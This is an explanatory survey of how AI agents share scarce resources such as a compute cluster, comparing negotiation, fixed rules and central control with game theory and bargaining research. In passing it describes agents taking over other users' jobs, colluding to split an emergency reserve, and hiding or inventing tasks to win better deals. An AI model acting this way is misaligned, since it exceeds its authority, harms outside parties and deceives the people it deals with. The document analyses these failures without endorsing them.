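# How AI agents share resources: negotiation, mediating rules and central control

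## The problem of sharing a resource among agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions with little step-by-step instruction. Its user is the person or organisation it acts for. Users now send agents to write code, book appointments and run experiments, and these agents increasingly need the same resources, such as a pool of processors, a code repository, a calendar or a stretch of road. Each of these is a shared resource, something that several agents need and that one agent's use can deny to another. Ordinary programs share resources too, but an operating system schedules its processes and the processes do not negotiate, as Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*. Agents may have to negotiate, because they have goals and the way resources are allocated affects whether they reach them.

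### One night on a shared cluster

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) experimentally compares separate agents with a single agent serving everyone. In one case, four researchers share a computing cluster overnight. Their jobs need 288 million output tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces, but the cluster has a budget of only 100 million.

| User | Work | Tokens needed | What the user says about it |
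|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 independent tests | 72 million | Evidence for Monday's launch decision; every gap matters |
| Viktor | 10 experimental runs | 54 million | Needed for a paper; later runs add less than the first few |
| Omar | 40 routine checks | 72 million | Keeps a dashboard current; drop as many as necessary |
| Rosa | A build in two stages | 90 million | For an experiment with no date yet; Friday is fine |

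All the jobs start automatically within about 25 minutes. If nobody intervenes, they together use about 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget in a little over five hours. The ninety jobs belonging to Nadia, Viktor and Omar each need about fifteen hours, so none of them would finish, which makes not intervening close to the worst allocation available.

Suppose each researcher has a separate agent and the agents bargain. Omar's agent offers to drop the routine checks, Rosa's agent withdraws until Friday, and the other two negotiate over what remains. They might settle on all forty of Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's runs, which together use 99 million tokens. Viktor would lose only about a fifth of the value of his ten runs, because the experiment's scoring gives the first five about four fifths of the total. But the agents have to learn this from one another, and that takes time.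 Once every job is under way, half an hour of talk uses up nearly 10 million tokens, and many of those go to jobs that the agents will then cancel.

A fixed rule could reach the same allocation without negotiation. The cluster's operator might announce in advance that launch decisions come first, publications second, routine work third and unscheduled work last. This works as long as users label their jobs honestly and the operator has anticipated the categories needed. If the rule instead gave each user an equal quota of 25 million tokens, the cluster would finish thirteen of Nadia's tests, thirteen of Omar's checks and four of Viktor's runs that night, but probably not Rosa's first stage.

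Or one controller could read all four requests, cancel Omar's and Rosa's jobs in the first minutes and allocate the cluster to the rest. Unlike a ranking written last month, it could also revise that allocation at midnight if the tests ran over their estimates. But four people would then depend on one controller's judgement of whose work matters. On this cluster any agent can cancel any job, with its name in the log, so each agent could in effect appoint itself controller, though the others might not accept it.

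### The vocabulary

In *negotiation*, agents exchange proposals or messages to reach an allocation that nobody outside the group has fixed. In a *peer-to-peer team*, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can message one another.

In *anticipation*, an agent chooses its action by predicting what the others will do. It does not need messages, but it can be combined with them. Omar's agent could look at the cluster's dashboard, guess that Nadia's agent will not back down, and cancel the routine checks without being asked. Yao, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, study a simplified version of this situation. Language-model agents compete for shares of one divisible resource over many rounds. Each agent sees only the market's past totals and does not know how many rivals it has or what they stand to gain.

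A *mediating rule* is a procedure, such as an ordering, a quota or a queue, that is fixed before the agents meet and determines who gives way. A *mediator* is a third party that acts by a published policy. Agents may delegate their decision to it or decline and act for themselves. A *central controller* is one agent or program with the authority to allocate the resource for everyone, and no agent can decline it. A controller that is a single AI agent serving all the users is usually called a *coordinator*.

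Real systems mix these approaches. In an auction, for instance, agents bargain within set rules. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents that share a queue each bid by naming the position they want, how long they need and a price. The rules limit each turn to five minutes, and each successful bidder pays its stated price from a private budget. *LLM-X* (2026) fixes less. Its rules set the types of message that personal agents use to negotiate, such as a call for proposals, an offer, an acceptance or a rejection, but leave the outcome to the agents.

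Google has combined competition, fixed rules and central control to share its own machines, with engineering teams in the place of agents. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each team lists the bundles of processors, memory and disk that would serve it equally well, and the most it would pay. The operator sets a starting price for each pool of machines according to how heavily teams already use it, to steer them towards idle machines. A program then adds up what the teams would take at those prices, raises the price wherever demand exceeds supply, and repeats until no pool is oversubscribed. All winners in a pool pay the same price per unit. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, the calculation took a few minutes.

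### Clashes that nobody wants, and overuse that everybody gains from

How much agents need negotiation, mediating rules or central control depends on what they stand to gain from one another's choices. Game theory, the mathematics of such choices, represents these gains in small tables.

Suppose agents A and B both need the only test machine in the next time slot. If both use it, their runs collide and fail, and if both wait, the slot goes unused. Neither agent's payoff depends on which of them goes first. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

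| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a problem of pure coordination. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The two obvious equilibria in the table are A going while B waits, and the reverse. In either one, an agent that switched would drop from 1 to 0. The table gives no reason to prefer either, so two identical agents that reason identically will both go or both wait. They need *symmetry breaking*, which is anything that makes otherwise identical agents act differently, such as a number, a turn or a random draw. If each agent tosses its own coin, they waste half the slots, but they waste none if they share one coin, with heads for A and tails for B. A traffic light coordinates drivers in the same way.

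Conventions also break symmetry, provided that all the agents have the same one. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one GPT-3.5 model on the American practice of pulling right for an ambulance and another on a convention of pulling left, taken from Indian driving rules. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for the same models without the special training. These are old models, but the problem was the mismatch between two sensible conventions, and following either one more skilfully would not have fixed it.

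The agent that yields often does slightly worse than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of a dropped phone call. Whoever calls back pays for the call and gets a payoff of 1, the other gets 2, and both get nothing if both call or both wait. Each would rather the other called, but both would rather make the call than stay disconnected. Without a signal or a custom, the best that two identical callers can do in equilibrium is for each to redial with probability one third. They then reconnect only four times in nine, and each averages two thirds. If a shared coin toss decided who called, each would average one and a half.

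A *social dilemma* is a harder case, in which each agent gains by taking more, but all are worse off if they all do. Suppose agents A and B draw on a common budget, and each can either restrain itself or overuse the budget.

| | B restrains | B overuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A overuses** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by overusing. If B overuses, A gets 0 by restraint and 1 by overusing. So A does better by overusing whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore overuse and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. This is the only equilibrium, since an agent that held back alone would fall from 1 to 0. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) states its general condition: overusing alone must give an agent more than joint restraint,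 joint restraint more than joint overuse, and joint overuse more than being the only one to hold back. With these numbers, taking turns at exploiting each other is also worse than joint restraint, because alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5.

Talking is enough for the agents to coordinate in the first table, but not in the second. In the first, as Hammond and colleagues point out for agents with the same preferences, one agent can announce its move and the others can follow, since nobody gains by lying or by ignoring the announcement. In the second, a promise doesn't change the payoffs. Even if A believes B's promise to hold back, A still gains 2 by breaking its own. The agents need another reason to keep the agreement, such as a penalty, a further meeting between the same agents, or a party with the power to enforce it.

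The overnight cluster has some of each problem. Nadia's and Viktor's agents each gain by keeping all their jobs running, but both lose if neither stops. Omar and Rosa have said that they would rather step aside than crowd out something important, so their agents have good reason to yield. An agent that knows only its own user's request cannot tell which situation it is in.

### What can go wrong

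The evidence on how agents share resources comes down to seven failures.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Each agent waits for something another holds, so none can proceed | Two agents each hold one test machine, and each needs both |
| Congestion | Too much simultaneous use slows the work or wastes it | Jobs exceed the cluster's rate limit, lose partial output and pay to produce it again |
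| Idle capacity | The resource goes unused while somebody needs it | Every agent cancels jobs to be polite, and tokens remain in the morning |
| Depletion | The agents exhaust the resource before it has done its work | The budget runs out after five hours with the jobs a third done |
| Unfair shares | Some users get far less than others without a good reason | The fastest agent claims the budget before the others have started |
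| Open conflict | Agents act against one another | One agent cancels a rival's jobs, and the rival restarts them |
| Collusion | The agents coordinate for their own or their users' benefit at the expense of others | Four agents agree to split a reserve meant for emergencies |

Hammond and colleagues sort such failures into three broader categories: miscoordination, when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, when agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, when agents cooperate but should not. Their "conflict" is wider than the open conflict in the table. It covers any outcome among agents with partly opposed interests that could have been better for one agent and no worse for the rest. It therefore includes a depleted commons where no agent ever acted against another.

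Collusion differs from the other problems because the agents succeed at what they are trying to do. It can also be hard to recognise. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of language models that collude in simulated markets, cites a survey by Idowu and colleagues that lists the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation as an open problem. Two agents that agree not to outbid each other for a time slot may be saving their users money or cheating the seller, and only the effect on the seller distinguishes the two cases.

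### Good, fair and safe

An allocation can pass one test and fail the next, so it helps to keep three of them separate.

Performance is the value the whole group got out of the resource, compared with the best possible plan. Fairness is how evenly that value was spread. Paliskara and colleagues measure fairness with the Jain index, which is the square of the users' total score divided by the number of users times the sum of their squared scores. With four users, the index is 1 when all fare equally well and 0.25 when only one gets anything. If each user's score is the fraction of their own work's value that gets done, the plan that funds Nadia fully and Viktor by half scores about 0.49, and the equal quotas score about 0.64. The quotas are fairer by this measure, but under them Nadia loses 27 tests that the launch decision needs, to make room for 13 checks that Omar was happy to drop. The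 index doesn't reflect what people said they could do without, so a low figure is a reason to look closer at a plan but not enough to judge it.

Agents act safely if they stay within their authority and don't harm users or outsiders. Foster formally separates safety from performance. A safety envelope is a set of states that an agent must never leave, whatever its goal, while regret is the gap between what the agent achieved and the best it could have achieved. An agent can stay inside the envelope and achieve very little. Agents can also perform well while acting unsafely. Paliskara and colleagues, who count takeovers of other users' jobs separately from the group's score, found that runs with takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. Similarly, the four agents that split an emergency reserve could do it efficiently and in exactly equal parts.

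### Three positions

Supporters of negotiation argue that agents should bargain with and anticipate one another, because each knows its own user's needs better than any outsider and can adjust when they change. Supporters of rules and mediators argue that a procedure known in advance is quicker and more predictable than negotiation, and harder for a clever or pushy agent to exploit. Supporters of a central controller argue that only a party that sees every request and has the authority to act can find the best allocation and carry it out.

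Methods of sharing a resource differ first in how they handle information. A central controller needs to know what each job is worth, which is a lot of information in a large system. Stokely and colleagues report that quotas set by hand work well for small, uniform systems but leave shortages in some pools and surpluses in others as the system grows. Asking users what they need does not solve the problem. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* notes that when schedulers divide capacity by weights, users have every reason to request the highest weight, and administrators who set the weights themselves make mistakes and lose time. Prices are one answer, since a bid costs the bidder something. But prices measure willingness to pay, which reflects need only if bidders' budgets are reasonable.

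Researchers also disagree about what present agents can be trusted to do. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) argue that agents built on language models need the explicit protocols, norms and institutions developed in earlier research on multi-agent systems, because free conversation in natural language has no guaranteed meaning. Their survey of what such agents lack supports the case for rules, but it also lists negotiation as missing, and systems such as *LLM-X* have since begun to supply it.

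The remaining disagreements are over facts that experiments can at least partly settle. Can agents built on similar models predict one another well enough to do without messages? Do their agreements survive when the resource runs short and an agent can gain by breaking one? Does bargaining still work with sixteen agents, or when one of them is much faster or more capable than the rest? Someone also has to act when talks fail, and Foster allows that adjudication may then be necessary, so even a negotiated system may need a rule or a controller behind it. People outside the bargain are harmed if the agents agree too well, but no agent represents them.

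## The case for letting agents negotiate

The first argument for negotiation is that it can use information a central operator lacks. On the overnight cluster, Rosa knows that Friday is soon enough for her build, and Omar knows that nobody will miss most of his checks. The operator who ranked the job types last month knew neither fact. Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the same grounds in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He said that the facts that determine the best use of a resource are scattered among many people, and that much of what each person knows about a particular time and place never reaches a planner.

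Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, applies the argument to AI agents in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity. An agent that has served someone for months could know that they tolerate loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, or that they would share a car if it added less than ten minutes to their commute. No council could collect such facts, and few residents would fill in a form to provide them.

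Until recently, software agents couldn't have this knowledge either. Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025) write in *Fetch.ai* that one of the main reasons the agents of the 1990s failed to catch on was the difficulty of telling a program what one wants. A human assistant booking a trip from London to Delhi knows without being told that a nine-hour stop in Moscow is not worth a £10 saving. Language models can pick up much of this from ordinary conversation.

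Supporters of negotiation also doubt that rules will hold among agents with different owners. In *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) imagine computers at two rival telephone companies, AT&T and MCI, balancing traffic across each other's lines. No single designer controls both, and if one company's machines follow a rule, the other's may do better by breaking it. So Zlotkin and Rosenschein look for arrangements that each agent has its own reason to keep.

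### Coase's argument and its conditions

The economist Ronald Coase supplied the other half of the case in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Suppose the last slot on a test machine is worth 8 to agent A's user and 5 to agent B's. If B holds the slot, A can buy it at any price between 5 and 8, and both users gain. If A holds it, B would offer at most 5, so A keeps it. A's job runs either way, and who holds the slot first affects only whether A's user pays B's.

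The deal creates a gain of 3. If finding each other, agreeing on a price and enforcing payment cost more than 3, B keeps the slot and A's more valuable job doesn't run. Coase's argument therefore depends on clear entitlements, low transaction costs and enforceable deals. He regarded costless bargaining as a benchmark, not a description of real life, where transaction costs prevent most such bargains.

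Krier claims that agents will make those costs very small. In one of the essay's examples, an agent whose user has a child with asthma posts a price for diesel trucks entering the street. A delivery truck's agent compares that price with the cost of another route, then either pays or reroutes the truck. If a neighbour in labour needs the road, everyone's agents drop their prices to clear it. Households would not negotiate with every passing truck themselves. *The Coasean Singularity?* also predicts that agents will cut transaction costs dramatically in digital markets, and Obadia (2026), in a research programme thesis for the British funding agency ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" them. Krier expects people to start with small matters, such as an office thermostat or the shared resources of an apartment block.

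Krier accepts that making bargaining easier doesn't settle everything. Somebody has to decide whether residents start with a right to quiet or their neighbours with a right to make noise, and the choice affects the bargain they reach as well as who ends up richer. A poor farmer may sell the right to clean air cheaply because the farmer needs cash now, and people often demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. Krier leaves the starting rights to existing law and democratic politics, and enforcement to the courts. A reader replied to the essay that some friction is useful because the effort shows that a person is serious. With AI, tailoring a job application takes almost no effort, which has made it harder to match applicants to jobs. If agents can claim urgency without giving anything up, it could likewise become harder to match a shared cluster's capacity to the tasks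 that need it most.

### The contract net: announce, bid, award

Researchers designed procedures for machines to bargain long before language models existed. Reid Smith's contract net, from around 1980, is one of the simplest. Suppose an agent needs a two-hour test finished by noon.

1. It *announces* the task, with its requirements, to the agents that run the test machines. It is now the task's manager.
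2. Each of those agents works out when it could finish, and those that can help *bid*. One offers 11:00 and another 11:40. A third is busy until the afternoon and stays silent.
3. The manager *awards* the task to the 11:00 bidder, which becomes the contractor.

A contractor can split its job and announce part of it, so the same agent may be a contractor for one task and a manager for another. The manager doesn't need to know every machine's workload, because each bidder uses what it alone knows. Thomas Malone's Enterprise system used a variant of this method to find the best available machine for each job. *LLM-X* follows the same pattern in the calls for proposals and offers it specifies for personal agents.

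Smith designed the contract net for machines working on a common problem, which have no motive to bid falsely. Agents with different users might bid falsely, for example by promising to deliver at 11:00 to win a task and then delivering at 13:00. Even an honest bidder can overcommit by offering the same two free hours to two managers and winning both tasks. With self-interested agents, the procedure needs more rules, such as a penalty for late delivery and an expiry time on each bid.

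### Trading concessions

The contract net matches a task to a bidder, but two agents that want the same hours need a way to compromise. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin's monotonic concession protocol, which Endriss (2006) sets out in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, formalises haggling. In each round, both agents propose a complete deal at the same time. After the first round, an agent may repeat its last proposal or replace it with one that the other agent likes better. They agree when one agent's proposal gives the other at least as much as the other's own proposal would. If neither concedes in a round, the negotiation ends and both get nothing.

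The protocol doesn't specify who should concede. For that, Rosenschein and Zlotkin took a rule from the economist Frederik Zeuthen, who published it in 1930. Each agent's willingness to risk a breakdown is

(value of its own proposal − value to it of the other's proposal) ÷ value of its own proposal.

The figure is close to 0 when an agent finds the other side's offer nearly as good as its own demand, because it would lose a lot in a breakdown, and close to 1 when the offer is almost worthless and the agent has little to lose. The agent with the lower figure concedes just enough to make the other agent's figure the lower one. If the figures are equal, both concede.

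Suppose agents A and B divide six hours on a test machine. Each hour is worth 10 to A. B gets most of its value from the first two hours.

| Hours for A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Value to B | 61 | 60 | 58 | 54 | 45 | 30 | 0 |
| The two values multiplied | 0 | 600 | 1,160 | 1,620 | 1,800 | 1,500 | 0 |

Each agent opens by asking for all six hours.

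| Round | Hours A asks for | Hours B offers A | A's willingness to risk breakdown | B's willingness | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Both |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | B |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.44 | A |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.17 | B |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | | | Agreement |

In round 2, A asks for 50 and B's offer is worth 10 to A, so A's figure is 40/50, or 0.80. B asks for 60 and A's proposal would give it 30, so B's figure is 30/60, or 0.50. B concedes because its figure is lower. It has to raise its offer by two hours, since raising it by one would still leave B with the lower figure. They end with four hours for A and two for B.

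Agents that follow Zeuthen's rule reach the deal with the largest product of their two values. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1956 that this happens because the agent whose current proposal has the smaller product concedes, or both concede if the products are equal. This deal is called the Nash bargaining solution, and no other deal could make one agent better off without making the other worse off. Zeuthen's original model doesn't let an agent leave for a better alternative while it is considering an offer. *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining* (Dias and Vetschera, 2019) extends the model to allow this.

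The rule uses only ratios, so multiplying all of B's values by ten would leave every figure in the second table unchanged. This means the agents don't need a common scale for their users' needs, but it also means an urgent launch gets no extra hours for being more important overall than somebody else's paper.

The rule also has a flaw in the last step. When both agents have equal figures and are one concession apart, each would rather let the other concede, and if both wait they get nothing. The agents can choose at random whether to hold firm, with probabilities that remove the incentive to cheat, but then some talks fail. Endriss's lecture notes *Bilateral Negotiation* (2006) describe a simpler alternative: each agent submits one proposal, the one with the larger product wins, and a coin toss breaks ties. This method is efficient and stable, and it takes a single round.

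Both procedures assume that the agents know each other's values and tasks. Endriss shows how an agent can gain by hiding a task. Two postal workers, Ann and Bob, each have letters for the same two addresses. The round trip is 4 kilometres to one address and 2 to the other. If they split the addresses, one saves 2 kilometres and the other saves 4, so with a coin toss each saves 3 on average. If Bob hides his letter for the nearer address, the deal with the largest product sends him there and Ann to the farther one. Bob delivers the hidden letter on the same trip and saves 4 for certain. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989) had already studied such lies in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, and their 1996 paper identifies a class of task-sharing problems in which a suitable procedure makes all lying pointless. In a wider class, an agent often gains by inventing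 a task.

With more than two agents, pairwise bargaining can get stuck. Endriss describes three agents in a ring, each holding its second choice while its left-hand neighbour holds its favourite. No two of them would both want to swap, but all three would gain from passing the items round. A group deal would fix this, but it isn't obvious what counts as a concession to a group. Endriss compares seven definitions. The loosest requires only that a concession please one other agent, which allows an agent to alternate between two proposals forever.

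### Keeping promises and forming customs

Repeated dealings can make an agent keep its word, which none of these procedures does. In the common budget described earlier, joint restraint gives each agent 3 a night, overusing alone gives 5, and joint overuse gives 1. Suppose each agent restrains itself until the other overuses, and then overuses every night after that. If *p* is the chance of another night after each one, keeping the promise is worth 3/(1 − *p*) in total, and breaking it is worth 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Keeping it is at least as good whenever *p* is one half or more. At exactly one half, the agents expect one further night, so restraint (3 + 3) and cheating (5 + 1) both bring a total of 6.

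This works only if the agents can see overuse, can recognise each other from one night to the next, and don't know which night is the last. If they know, both overuse on the last night because they have no future to protect. That removes the reason for restraint on the night before, and so on back to the first night. Even when these conditions hold, repetition doesn't guarantee restraint, since two agents that always overuse are also in equilibrium.

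Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open models on this game for ten rounds with the same payoffs. Agents running on ten of the models cooperated at least 73% of the time on average, while those on the other two cooperated 7% of the time or less. The high rates were fragile. Listing the two options in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, and asking another to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99. Neither change affected the payoffs, so these two models' cooperation is hard to explain as a calculation about the future. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current agents.

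Agents may also settle on customs that nobody designed. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 copies of a language model at random. In each pairing, both agents picked one of ten letters. They each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five encounters, and their prompts didn't mention a group. Every population still settled on a single letter, in about fifteen rounds for three of the four models tested, and groups of up to 200 agents also converged. In a version with two letters, agents nearly always repeated a letter that had just matched and switched after a mismatch, which is enough to spread one choice through the group.

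Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known result. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues respond that every model they asked described the game as having one partner. Sticking to the first successful letter, which the models gave as the best strategy, would have left different pairs with different letters. Bin Tareaf's results support a middle position, that similar models start with a shared bias towards some names and then form a convention by interacting. Ten of twelve models formed conventions when all agents were given the names in the same order. When each agent was given its own shuffled list, seven of the eight models tested still converged every time, but took about one and a half to two and a half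 times as long.

A convention that nobody designed can still be biased or easy to overturn. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that populations favoured one letter even when individual agents had no initial preference. They also planted agents that always used a rival letter. With one model, these agents could overturn an established convention when they made up as little as 2% of the population, but with another they had to make up 67%. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed strong and weak models in one group and gave each type its own meaningless label. The strongest model's label won most often in all seven model families. In groups split evenly between two Claude models, the larger one's label won 81% of the time. The choice between meaningless labels harms nobody, but if stronger models also set the custom for who goes first on a shared machine, the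 users of weaker agents might regularly lose out.

### What private information costs

In Coase's example, both agents know that the slot is worth 8 to one user and 5 to the other. If each knows only its own user's value, B has a reason to overstate what it would lose and A to understate what it would gain, and they may miss a deal that would help both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no procedure can fully prevent such missed deals.

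Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller with a single item, where each knows only how much it values the item itself. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range. The ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. Both care only about their expected gain, including money. Under these assumptions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does, both sides take part willingly, and no outsider adds money.

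In the slot example, to remove A's reason to understate its value, the price A pays must not depend on what A reports, so A should pay B's value, 5. By the same reasoning, B should receive A's value, 8, and somebody has to supply the difference of 3. More elaborate payment schemes can narrow this gap on average, but the theorem shows that they can't close it.

The loss can be moderate. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible procedure allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. That blocks nearly half of the worthwhile trades, but they are the least valuable ones, so the procedure still captures about 84% of the possible gains.

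A mediator faces the same limit, because agents can decline to use it and it must learn their values from them. But a central controller that nobody can refuse can use balanced payments that make honesty worthwhile, though some users may end up worse off than if they had been left alone. Negotiators do better when the starting shares are more equal. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987) that part-owners with roughly equal shares can always pass the item to whoever values it most, since none of them knows in advance whether it will be buying or selling.

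Agreement is harder to reach when a deal needs everyone's consent. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite found in 1990 that, in a broad class of such cases, the chance of agreement falls towards zero as the group grows, even if the project is worth its cost. Krier considers a developer who needs every homeowner on a street to agree. The essay's solution is for owners to privately enter the lowest price they would accept and for software to combine the entries into a single offer. Every owner gets the same price, so exaggerating supposedly gains nothing. But a price that satisfies everyone has to cover the highest entry, so the owner who made that entry can raise the price by exaggerating. Krier also proposes a recurring charge on the price each owner claims, which would discourage exaggeration but would require someone with the authority to collect it.

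### What the argument requires

Taken on its supporters' own terms, the case for negotiation depends on conditions that experiments and real systems can check:

- Every agent knows who holds what if they make no deal.
- Agents know their users' needs and bargain for them faithfully.
- Talking costs less than it gains, counting whatever the resource loses in the meantime.
- Agents don't lose many worthwhile deals by hiding or exaggerating what their users need.
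- Both sides understand an agreement in the same way and keep it when the resource runs short, whether because they will meet again or because someone can penalise a breach.
- A faster or more capable agent can't take a larger share for that reason alone. Wooldridge and colleagues note that earlier researchers designed protocols specifically to deny an advantage to the agent with the better processor.
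- Everyone who bears the cost of a deal has an agent in the talks. Otherwise a successful negotiation may be collusion.
- Users can live with what happens if the talks fail.

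## The case for rules and mediators

Agents may struggle to meet some of these conditions once a negotiation starts, so supporters of rules and mediators want to settle as much as possible before the agents meet. A designer sets up the interaction so that no agent gains by departing from an outcome that is good for all of them. Each agent can still pursue its own user's goals, and supporters don't expect agents to be generous or to share the same values.

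### Forbidding actions in advance

Around 1990, a Stanford project called Gofer planned to put about a hundred mobile robots in a new building, with members of the department each programming their own. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) uses the project to show the problems with two ways of preventing collisions. One person can't program all the robots, since they have many owners and new ones keep arriving. But if the robots resolve each conflict as it comes up, they must either negotiate at every step or overload a central traffic controller with requests. A rule that every robot keeps to the right of the path prevents head-on meetings without any negotiation.

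Shoham and Tennenholtz call such a rule a social law. Formally, it is a set of constraints, each pairing an action with the conditions under which no agent may take it. The overnight cluster might have a law against starting a routine job before midnight. Each agent plans as it likes within the law and can count on the others to follow it too. Queueing rules serve a similar purpose for traffic on computer networks.

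Researchers have worked out several traffic laws for robots on a square grid. One law, for robots that can't sense one another, has them all move constantly along a single winding circuit through every square. This prevents collisions, but on a grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a robot that wants the square just behind it has to travel almost a million steps.

A better law is possible if robots can see others on neighbouring squares. It lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, with alternate rows running right and left and alternate columns running down and up. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and ties go to the robot travelling along a column. Further rules cover how robots leave the streets and wait their turn inside a block. As long as there are few robots for the size of the grid, a trip that would take a robot 1,000 steps alone takes roughly 3,000.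 Long trips use hardly any extra energy, because a waiting robot can switch off. If robots can also restart quickly after a stop, they can skip most of the waiting. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that better acceleration might be worth more than sophisticated communication between robots.

Simpler laws can cause deadlock. If each robot gives way to the one on its right, four robots that reach a crossing together will all wait forever. A common rule against deadlock is to make every agent claim resources in the same order. A law can also be too strict. A ban on all movement would prevent every collision, but no robot could get anywhere. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore call a law *useful* only if each agent has a legal plan for getting from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents legally do.

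Finding a useful law is hard in general. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means a computer can check a proposed law quickly but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The problem is hard because constraints interact. An agent may be able to complete one stage of its plan only if the law bans some action, yet need that same action at another stage. But the designer has to solve the problem only once, before the agents start. The problem also becomes manageable when an agent's state divides into separate parts, such as a robot's position and the angle of its arm, and only a few constraints affect each part.

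People who write laws in advance can't foresee every case. One precaution is to forbid as little as possible. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) looks for useful laws with the fewest constraints, because these leave an agent the most room to change its behaviour when its abilities or goals change. Another precaution is to include in the law a procedure for settling the conflicts it fails to prevent.

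All of this assumes that the agents obey, and Shoham and Tennenholtz left open what happens if some don't. In the common budget from the background section, a law against overuse would give each agent 3 instead of 1, but an agent that broke it alone would get 5. *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) addresses this problem for agents with different designers. A law is stable if an agent can't improve its guaranteed result by breaking the law while the other agent obeys. Some encounters have a stable law but no stable convention, because a convention fixes one action for each agent and a law can permit several. Other encounters have no stable law.

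An operator who controls access can make the forbidden action impossible, for instance by having the cluster reject the job. In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) apply this idea to the choice of agents. In their example, two users pick agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use a strong model or a cheap one, and the second user can add a tool that looks up market prices. Without intervention, both choose the cheap model, the second user adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, their total rises from 7.80 to 8.47. But the first user gets the entire gain and the second drops to 3.85, so the second user has a reason to look for a way round the ban. Madmon and Tennenholtz recognise that an intervention can hurt people who did well without it, and suggest that designers could require every participant to end up at least as well off as before.

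### Giving agents a shared signal

Drivers obey a traffic light, though it can't force them to stop, because driving through a red light is dangerous when the other road has a green one. The mathematician Robert Aumann formalised this idea in 1974 as *correlated equilibrium*. A device randomly picks a combination of actions, using probabilities that everyone knows, and recommends to each agent its own action. The arrangement is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by ignoring its recommendation while the others follow theirs.

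The shared coin in the background section is the simplest such device, but private recommendations can do better. Suppose two agents share one machine, and each can run its job at half or full speed. If both choose full speed, the machine crashes.

| | B at half speed | B at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A at half speed** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A at full speed** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If a public coin toss decides who gets full speed, each agent averages 4.5. Alternatively, a program could choose with equal probability among three combinations: both at half speed, only A at full speed, or only B at full speed. It sends each agent only that agent's own speed. If A receives "full", B must have received "half", so A gets 7 by obeying and 6 by slowing down. If A receives "half", B is equally likely to be at either speed, so A averages 4 by obeying and 3.5 by speeding up. Both agents therefore obey, and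 each averages 5. The instructions have to be private because if A could see that both had received "half", it would speed up and get 7.

Such signals are also easier to design than social laws. Given a full table of payoffs, a computer can find a correlated equilibrium efficiently, because the conditions for agents to obey the signals are linear inequalities.

But signals don't work in a social dilemma. Each agent sharing the common budget gains more by overusing it, whatever the other agent does, so no signal can give an agent a reason to restrain itself. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists two other devices that fail for the same reason: non-binding talk, and a public commitment by one agent before the other moves.

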